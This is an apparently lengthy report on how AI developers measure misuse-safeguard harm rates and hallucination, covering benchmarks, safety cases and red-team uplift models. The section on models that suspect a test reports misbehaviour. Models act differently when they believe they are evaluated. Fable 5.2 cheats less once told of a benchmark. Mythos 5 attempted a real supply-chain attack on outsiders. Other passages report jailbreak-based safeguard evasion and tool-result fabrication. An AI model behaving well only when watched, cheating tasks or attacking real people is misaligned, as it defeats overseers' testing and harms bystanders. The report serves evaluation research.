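The 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easily the unit of a harm rate becomes unclear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts only about half of the responses were bad. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users. Only one of the nine developers' documents that Kaur reviewed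 gave the exact numbers of failures and trials for any harm rate.

Comparing two versions takes a larger test than putting a bound on one version's harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. With AdvBench, it would detect the fall only 23% of the time. Large differences can be detected with far fewer prompts. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was more than 30 percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, and a few dozen independent requests would have been enough to establish some improvement.

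### Realistic inputs and results that generalise

Kaur's paper sets two conditions besides having enough trials. The inputs must represent those the system will receive in use, and the results must hold beyond the particular prompts tested.

Even a large benchmark can fail the second condition. Ten thousand direct requests for malware show little about how an assistant handles disguised ones. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This may not be a fault, since a test of misuse should resemble attacks and most users aren't attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders have little to compare a benchmark with.

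The third condition fails when a model has learned to refuse certain wordings of a request but still answers it in another form. Developers can check for this by testing several versions of each request and by testing whole families of attack that they kept out of training. The difference between the success rates of familiar and unfamiliar attacks better indicates what a new attacker might achieve than either rate alone.

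Kaur's results also depend on assumptions. Kaur assumes the harm rates, because published estimates are scarce, and uses formulas that treat trials as roughly independent. Every rate depends on the scoring rule, because a grader who flags borderline answers will find more harm in the same model than one who flags only complete instructions. Reasonable changes in these assumptions might alter the exact percentages, but they do not change the broad conclusion that tests of ordinary size are adequate for harm rates around 1% and inadequate at 0.01%.

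### Models that suspect a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This weakens the last two conditions, because inputs that look realistic to the testers may not look realistic to the model, and good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

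A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked this suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the other results in the system card for this effect.

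Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models at the start of a task that it belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used one artificial task, so the result is only suggestive.

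Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a large one. Stating the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from stating an incorrect one. This may be consistent with peralice's result, since a sentence about measuring "agent behaviour" strongly hints at the purpose.

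A model's suspicion that it is being tested can lead to real harm. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cyber tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Evaluators therefore can't just assume that test results are too favourable and discount them.

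Most of this evidence is about how models behave when working on their own, not whether they refuse harmful requests. Trained refusals are probably vulnerable to the same problem, because the model itself decides whether to refuse. A separate classifier that makes only one narrow decision is probably less vulnerable.

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model suspected it was being tested about as often as models do in ordinary use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The method is promising for common failures, but it can't replace red-teaming because ordinary conversations contain few skilled attacks.

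### The UK institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step procedure for developers to address these concerns. The institute also supplies a template of questions to go with the steps.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. The AI Security Institute suggests turning a usage rule, such as one forbidding malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. Taken literally, that requirement is probably unattainable, but the institute also recommends naming the attackers and the assumptions, which narrows the requirement. Anthropic's expectation that Fable 5's classifiers would withstand several days of attack by top experts does this fairly well because it specifies who is attacking and for how long. The claim "no uplift relative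 to Opus 4.8" specifies neither. Deciding which attackers matter and how much delay is enough requires judgement about the harm, which test results can't supply.

Next the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system. The institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and need not be shared with everyone, but a reviewer without them may be unable to tell whether the tests covered the real product. The developer may also need more than one list. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate assessment for each major configuration, so Anthropic would need one for Fable 5.2 customers whose conversations it stores and another for those whose conversations it doesn't. The institute's procedure excludes safeguards against theft of the model. That is a reasonable boundary, but a thief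 with Fable's weights would have the model without its classifiers.

The third step is to gather evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to examine what the developer has collected. Combining the evidence takes judgement because the different kinds aren't interchangeable. For example, blocking a million prompts from an old dataset doesn't make up for one working universal jailbreak. The time a red team needs to find such a jailbreak is often more informative. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a rise in this time from minutes to several hours between model generations. GovAI also wants developers to publish how often their safeguards block harmless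 prompts, using tests shared across companies.

The developer then plans how to reassess the safeguards after release, when many more people will be looking for ways around them. It must decide how often to retest and which discoveries should trigger an earlier test. A fixed annual review would be of little use for Claude Fable, which went from version 5 in June 2026 to 5.2 in November.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient. The institute recommends letting outsiders criticise the reasoning and publishing a version of it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. But the five steps set no minimum standard, so a developer could follow all of them, set itself a weak requirement and correctly conclude that it had met it. Anyone who could read the requirement would at least be able to see that it was weak.

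### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the lack of a pass mark for safeguards, including what to measure and what result would justify a release. The institute and its collaborators proposed one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which uses a hypothetical developer.

Safety cases are older than AI assistants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. In the simplest kind, a developer argues that its model isn't capable of causing the harm. The imaginary developer can't argue that, because its model would be dangerous without safeguards, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

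The example covers only attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each, who need at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. The developer builds its estimate in stages.

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make.
2. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. A grader compares each answer with what the unprotected model would give and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (equally helpful).
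3. The developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours each red-teamer spent getting round the safeguards. It doesn't actually ban red-teamers' accounts, because that would disrupt the test. It adds to their recorded time instead, using a separate team's estimate of how long a banned user would need to get a new account.
4. An "uplift model" converts the hours into risk. Experts estimate how many people will try each year, how long they will persist, their chance of success after a given time, and the damage if they succeed.
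5. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant and compares the difference with its threshold.

The central assumption is that safeguards cost attackers time. If a novice needs time *t* to make *r* requests of an unprotected assistant, and getting round the safeguards for those requests takes a further *E*(*r*), then the novice has the same chance of success after *t* + *E*(*r*) hours as an unhindered user has after *t*. The yearly risk is

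*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. For the risk without an assistant, *p*(*t*) should be the success curve for people working without AI. The formula printed in the paper uses the curve for the unprotected assistant instead, which must be a slip, since every safeguarded assistant would then appear to make the world safer.

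An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose 50 novices a year each spend 200 hours on an attempt, and 1% would succeed without AI. With an unprotected assistant, a novice makes one useful request every four hours and has a 3% chance of success after 100 hours and a 10% chance after 200. If the safeguards add four hours to each request, a novice completes only 25 requests in 200 hours, the same number as in 100 hours without safeguards, so the chance of success is 3%. The expected number of successes per year is 0.5 without AI, 5 with the unprotected assistant and 1.5 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards remove most of the added risk, but the assistant still causes one extra success a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the damage and the threshold.

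The result depends heavily on numbers that no red team can measure, such as the number of attempts each year. With 500 attempts a year instead of 50, the estimated uplift would be ten times higher under the same safeguards. In the paper's outline, "expert assessment" is the only evidence offered for several claims, including that the requests are representative and that the experts' own estimates are cautious. The threshold is also a judgement. The grades that Stelling and colleagues gave to company frameworks showed that few companies have stated one in measurable terms.

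The evidence from the red-team stage is stronger, because the developer can deliberately make the test hard on the safeguards. Red-teamers may attempt the requests in any order, while a real novice would have to follow the project's order. The developer hires people who are better than novices at getting round safeguards, pays them for success, and makes sure that they own no shares in the company. Paying people through a public bounty programme has the same purpose, though the number of participants doesn't by itself show how hard they tried. The shape of the curve beyond the hours that the team worked remains uncertain. Someone who needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak may need almost no time for each request after that, so extending the early part of the curve in a straight line could be badly wrong.

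The uplift model rests on six assumptions. The paper acknowledges that some are false but argues that a developer can make all of them cautious, which is more plausible for some assumptions than for others. The model assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. If they do worse than that, the estimate will be too high, which is cautious. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year. But an assistant that makes a difficult crime look feasible might attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the estimate would then be too low unless the experts had allowed for them. The model also treats attempts as independent, although one person's discovery can help everybody else.

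To address shared discoveries, the paper has the developer keep testing after release and fix any problem within a month. In a worst-case simulation, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards completely ineffective, but the yearly risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices still need a long time to complete an attempt. A month for repairs therefore looks short enough, but both periods come from example settings. The developer also has to learn of the jailbreak first, and people who intend to use it have no reason to report it.

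This timing suits slow projects such as making a pathogen, the case covered by the paper's detailed argument. It suits computer intrusion much less well, because an intruder may need only a few requests and a few days. There are also far more ways into a computer network than an expert could list. The paper acknowledges both difficulties. It suggests that a developer facing many routes to harm test the easiest ones, or those most like harmless work, on the assumption that the others would be harder. It leaves fast attacks as an open problem.

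The developer must claim that the model behaves in the test as it will in deployment. The paper accepts this partly because models don't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Results on test awareness since May 2025 make that harder to accept without checking. The paper also argues that even a model with bad aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices cause large-scale harm, and this reason still has some force.

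If a developer responds to this uncertainty by choosing a pessimistic value at every stage, multiplying those values can produce an alarming estimate for a fairly safe product. The paper warns that such evaluations may end up "crying wolf". Publishing the estimate under several sets of assumptions would be more useful, because readers could see whether the release decision depends on the red team's results or on a guess about the number of attackers.

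### What an argument about hallucination would need

A similar argument about hallucination would not need to model an attacker. It would support a claim such as "fewer than one in 1,000 of this product's answers to medical questions contain a false statement that could lead to serious injury." To defend that claim, a developer would need to define the population of questions, set a severity scale and measure the grader's errors.

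Real conversations are the obvious source for the population, which must not come from the developer's idea of a typical question. As an example of what is possible, Williams and colleagues used simulations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, including deceiving users about the use of tools, and then checked the forecasts against real use after release. Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking", which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns, 21 times as often as predicted.

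Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what people asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Simulation accuracy matters for hallucination because many answers now depend on web search or other tools. The sample also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so a hallucination study with the same exclusions couldn't support a claim about summaries of uploaded documents.

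Without a severity scale, an error count can make the worse product look better. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers. One makes 20 errors, all trivial, and the other makes five trivial errors and one serious one. The second makes fewer errors, but it is the worse product if a serious error counts for more than 15 trivial ones. Somebody has to choose that weight, and a doctor and a novelist would choose differently. A developer could avoid a single weight by reporting each level of severity separately. The rule of three would then apply to the worst level. If reviewers found no dangerous errors in 2,000 answers, the rate could still be 0.15%, or 1,500 in every million answers.

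Grading is the easiest part to get wrong. Evaluators usually can't afford to have experts check thousands of answers, so they use another language model. Suppose that 1% of answers are really false, and that the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It will report an error rate of 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the answers it flags will be correct. The evaluator can adjust for this:

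true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

But the adjustment works only if the evaluator knows the grader's error rates precisely. If the false-alarm rate might be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the true error rate might be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, and grading more answers won't narrow that range. The evaluator would do better to have people check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it passed, because checking only flagged answers wouldn't reveal the errors it missed.

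The developer would also have to report how often the assistant abstained. Otherwise the assistant could meet almost any limit on false statements by declining difficult questions.

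## Benchmark tests of hallucination

The most common way to measure hallucination is to ask a model a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a closed-book test, the model gets no documents, web search or other tools, so it has to answer from memory. Such tests are easy to repeat and can be used to compare models from different developers.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test that the researchers' company, the independent tester Artificial Analysis, built and still runs. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Each question has one short answer, such as the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The instructions tell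 the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another language model then grades each response against the reference answer, which here is 24.8. It marks "24.8" correct, "28.0" incorrect, and "25" partially correct because the figure is right but not precise enough. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the grader records an abstention. Many other tests have no partially correct category and grade every response as correct, incorrect or abstained.

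### Three hallucination rates from one result

After grading, evaluators must choose what to divide the number of wrong answers by to get an error rate. In 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had built. The last four rows of this table are calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
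| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

A developer could truthfully report three different hallucination rates for gpt-5-thinking-mini, depending on the denominator. OpenAI's method divides wrong answers by all questions, which would give 26%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws its questions from a database of linked facts, leaves abstentions out of the denominator of its main rate, which would give 54%. Artificial Analysis divides by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions, which would give 33%.

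The most useful error rate depends on the reader. The share of all questions answered wrongly measures how often the model would mislead people if their questions resembled the test's. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, this was 26%. Someone who already has an answer needs the share of the model's answers that were wrong, which was more than half.

Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. This is a good measure of whether a model admits ignorance, but the rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50%. If its developer teaches it ten of the facts on which it had abstained, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 67% because the 20 are now divided by 30 questions instead of 40.

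The net score, in the last row, doesn't depend on a choice of denominator. But it counts one right answer as making up for one wrong answer, which few doctors would accept. A model that abstains on every question also scores zero, which is higher than either of OpenAI's models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 they tested, though even the most cautious of those attempted 42% of the questions.

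### Does scoring encourage guessing?

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24% to 22%, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps to explain why models still hallucinate. A model without information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses "September 10", but no chance if it answers "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. The research paper that accompanied OpenAI's post compares models to students facing hard exam questions. Developers who want high scores on the leading benchmarks end up with models that guess.

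The proposed remedy is negative marking. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

A test can award one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deduct *k* points for a wrong answer. When *k* is 0, any guess is worthwhile. When *k* is 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When *k* is 9, it should be at least 90% sure. OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, arguing that adding a few hallucination tests scored this way won't be enough while hundreds of accuracy-only tests still reward guessing.

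The arithmetic is sound, but it explains only some hallucinations. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers are not always guesses, because models also reproduce popular misconceptions. A model that is 95% confident of something false will answer even when *k* is 9. Negative marking therefore works only to the extent that a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. OpenAI argues that this is achievable, and that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

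Like benchmarks, training on human preferences encourages confident answers, because raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The same paper gives the example of WildBench, a test based on real user chats. WildBench awards partial credit for uncertainty, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" would still score below a fair answer with minor hallucinations. This supports Kalai and colleagues' general argument about incentives, but it also means that reforming the leaderboards might not change models very much.

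### More right answers and more wrong ones

Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had a higher net score than Opus 4.8 on all four factual tests Anthropic used, but it gave more wrong answers on three of them. Two of the tests were AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of hard questions. The other two were Google's SimpleQA Verified (a revised version of OpenAI's SimpleQA) and ECLeKTic (which covers twelve languages). Mythos 5 gave more correct answers than any earlier Claude model on every test except SimpleQA Verified, where it came within a percentage point of the best.

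Mythos 5 also had more situational hallucinations than Opus 4.8. On 500 prompts that called for an unavailable tool, Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. On another 500 that referred to something missing, such as an attachment, it responded properly 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic attributes this to a greater readiness to answer. On factual questions, that readiness adds both right and wrong answers. When an attachment is missing, any summary of it is invented, so answering more often adds only inventions. Mythos 5 also has more factual knowledge than Opus 4.8, which raises its scores on factual tests but can't help it describe a missing file.

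Mythos 5 doesn't attempt every question, though. In another test, Anthropic asked it for the exact command to run a program that wasn't in its training data, and gave it no way to look the command up. Mythos 5 scored perfectly by admitting it didn't know. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when the user passed on a teammate's subtly wrong command and the model had tools to check it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command and then correct itself.

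The results for false premises were also mixed. Anthropic asked factual questions about invented things, both directly and as if the things existed. Opus 4.8 was the best at rejecting the premise in both cases, and Mythos 5 came second. But when a user proposed a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem, Mythos 5 reached the right answer more often than any Opus model. On these problems, being able to find the solution probably matters more than being cautious.

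Anthropic built the unavailable-tool set from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, hallucinated, so the set is unusually hard. The 87% figure therefore doesn't mean that Mythos 5 invents a result 13% of the time when a tool is missing in ordinary use. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer, because Anthropic didn't use either model to choose the prompts.

### Independent scores for current models

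Outside testing supports Anthropic's account. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 on AA-Omniscience, seven points above the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. The Decoder, a technology news site, described Fable 5's hallucination rate of 55% as middling.

The table below uses Artificial Analysis' definition of "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis published most of the figures, and the others follow from its formulas. The Fable 5.2 row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set it introduced in October 2026.

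| Model | Tested | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Nov 2025 | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Sept 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

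Models have improved greatly on this test. In November 2025 Opus 4.1 led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Fable 5.2 now scores 67, even though the revision lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

The hallucination rate alone would hide much of this. Fable 5.2's rate is more than twice Haiku 4.5's, but it gives wrong answers to only about half as many questions. A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a very low rate. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

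Fable 5.1 repeated the pattern that Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it had the highest accuracy the company had measured until then, but it also attempted 93.4% of the questions and gave more wrong answers than Fable 5. The two models' net scores were therefore about the same, but with a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would score about −1 and Fable 5.1 about −4. Claude Opus 5 also tends to answer when it is uncertain, and The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 50% for it.

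Artificial Analysis counts AA-Omniscience towards its main Intelligence Index, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues proposed. But a one-point penalty for a wrong answer only discourages answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. It gave Anthropic no reason to prefer the more cautious Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Google seems to have taken a different approach with Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's progress partly to fewer hallucinations, and its hallucination rate on the current leaderboard is 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon followed in October and had the highest AA-Omniscience score at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). But the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) noted that the hallucination rate had risen from 4% to 11%.

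The current leaderboard lists a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how long the model works on each question. The 11% probably comes from the high setting, which Artificial Analysis used for its launch results. If so, a customer could nearly triple the rate by changing one setting, and a claim about "Gemini 4 Carbon" needs to include the setting.

Fable 5's figures also changed between tests. Its June net score of 40 and hallucination rate of 55% imply that it answered about 61% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% in September. Artificial Analysis may have changed the questions or settings, or the product may have changed. In June, about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, including some from AA-Omniscience, went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted those answers in Fable 5's score. This was reasonable because customers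 would get the same fallback, but it means the score describes the product rather than Mythos 5.

### Tests with a source document

Grounded tests measure whether a model reports a document faithfully, which closed-book tests can't do. Evaluators supply the document and check the response against it. Vectara, a company that sells search software to businesses, runs a well-known grounded leaderboard. Each model summarises the same documents, and Vectara's own model checks for statements that the documents don't support. A short summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so the length of the summaries matters when interpreting the error rate.

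Vectara's leaderboard can also lag behind new model releases. When the software vendor CodingFleet reproduced its results from May 2026, Vectara had not yet tested several recent models on its newer set of documents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines a test of answers grounded in supplied documents with tests of memory, web search and image understanding. A response fails the grounded test if it doesn't properly address the request, which stops a model from scoring well by being vague. In the first results for the full suite, in December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of 68.8%. It scored 83.8% with search, 76.4% from memory, 69.0% on supplied documents and 46.1% on images. Even with the right document, the model sometimes failed to give a good answer, though the grounded tasks are also longer and harder to satisfy than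 a request for a single fact.

Google built FACTS and a Google model ranked first on it, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. AA-Omniscience provides some for the memory part of FACTS, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led that benchmark until Fable 5 overtook it. The same concern applies to SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, and to Google's SimpleQA Verified. But SimpleQA Verified corrected problems in the original, including duplicate questions and wrong reference answers, and rival developers such as Anthropic now use it.

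A single fabrication can ruin an otherwise good professional document. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Its graders check each piece of work against the source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a client would react to an invented clause in a contract than taking off a point would be.

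### How much web access changes

Web search can greatly raise a model's score on a test of facts. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while a version built for web search answered 90%. By September, it said some models were close to 100%, presumably with search. An error rate measured without search, such as o4-mini's 75%, is therefore a poor guide to how often a product with search would mislead someone who asked the same questions.

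SimpleQA questions are well suited to search because each has one undisputed answer that has usually been published. FACTS includes search questions that require the model to find several facts in turn, and Gemini 3 Pro still missed about 16% of those. OpenAI also points out that some questions can't be answered because the information is unavailable or the question is too ambiguous. A model with search still needs to recognise these and abstain.

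AA-Omniscience tests models without search, but Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's memory still matters when it can search. A model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing, and one that overestimates what it can recall may skip a search it needs. They suggest that a model like Haiku 4.5, which recalls relatively little but often declines to answer when it lacks the information, could suit a system that passes difficult questions to outside tools. This is plausible, but a test without tools can't confirm it. The error rate of real products with search also depends on which pages they find, so evaluators have to check the products' actual answers.

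### Faulty questions, graders and leaks

The test can also mark a correct answer wrong. A simple grading method checks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers, but the list may omit a correct one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that a failed match therefore doesn't prove that a model hallucinated.

A grading model can recognise an equivalent answer, but it also makes mistakes. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared several candidates with human graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with them most closely. A Google model therefore grades Google's other models. Short answers such as "24.8" leave little room for favouritism, which could matter more in a test of long summaries.

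In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of related questions, each built around a question that at least three of four people had answered correctly. They removed 115 groups, nearly half, because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. A benchmark with less thorough checks probably keeps some questions like these and counts good answers to them as errors.

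Kelly and colleagues graded answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had Claude Fable 5.2, a model from a rival developer, review the answers marked wrong. Claude flagged only 3% of them as possibly right, so the grader was probably not too harsh. The review didn't cover answers marked right, so it couldn't reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

Leaked questions also inflate scores. A closed-book test is supposed to reward a model for having learned a fact from its training text. If that text also contained the test's questions and answers, the model could do well without knowing much else about the subject. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on its public questions with their scores on questions it keeps private. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions on average. Widespread memorisation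 should have made them do better. A few models could still have seen the public questions without changing the average much, and the private questions aren't completely secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

### Consistency across repeated tries

*Humanity's First Exam* measures whether a model stays right when asked again, whereas most benchmarks report how often it is right on a single try. It has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four, and the prompts in each group test the same simple skill in slightly different ways. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. From these runs they estimated how often a model would get all four prompts in a group right four times each, for 16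 correct answers in total.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Requiring a model to get all 16 tries right inevitably lowers its score somewhat. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of failing on each try, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

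Someone who asks the same question twice may notice an unstable error, because the answers differ, but a stable error, repeated in both answers, will look like confirmation. Kalai and colleagues tried a method in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree, and it also misses stable errors.

The scores include several kinds of failure, so they are not hallucination rates. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. Only 8% came from accepting a false premise or giving the textbook answer to a familiar puzzle whose details had changed. Those errors are closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. Kelly and colleagues also count refusals as failures, though a refusal may be unhelpful without being a false statement. Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% instead of 63.0% if its refusals counted as correct. These differences help explain why Fable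 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience but comes only ninth here.

A wrong answer does less harm if it expresses uncertainty. A grading model labelled Anthropic's models as hedging on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. When a second model repeated the labelling, Anthropic's figure fell to 26%, but the order stayed the same. Kelly and colleagues didn't check the correct answers for hedging, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right, in which case hedging wouldn't help users identify wrong answers.

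The failure rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Individual human testers, working without calculators or web search, answered 90.8% of the final benchmark's original questions correctly. The top twelve models all scored higher than that on a single try across the full set. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 in a row right.

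More reasoning made the models more consistent, though mainly on text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its 16-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Extra effort helps when a model can work out the answer from the question. AA-Omniscience instead tests whether a model remembers facts, and the same model's hallucination rate on it appears to have been higher at the higher setting.

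## Errors found in deployed assistants

Auditors put questions to a finished product, with its web search and default settings, and check the whole answer a user would see. Audits differ in who chooses the questions, who judges the answers and what counts as an error, and reported error rates range from under 5% to more than 70%.

### Answers about the news

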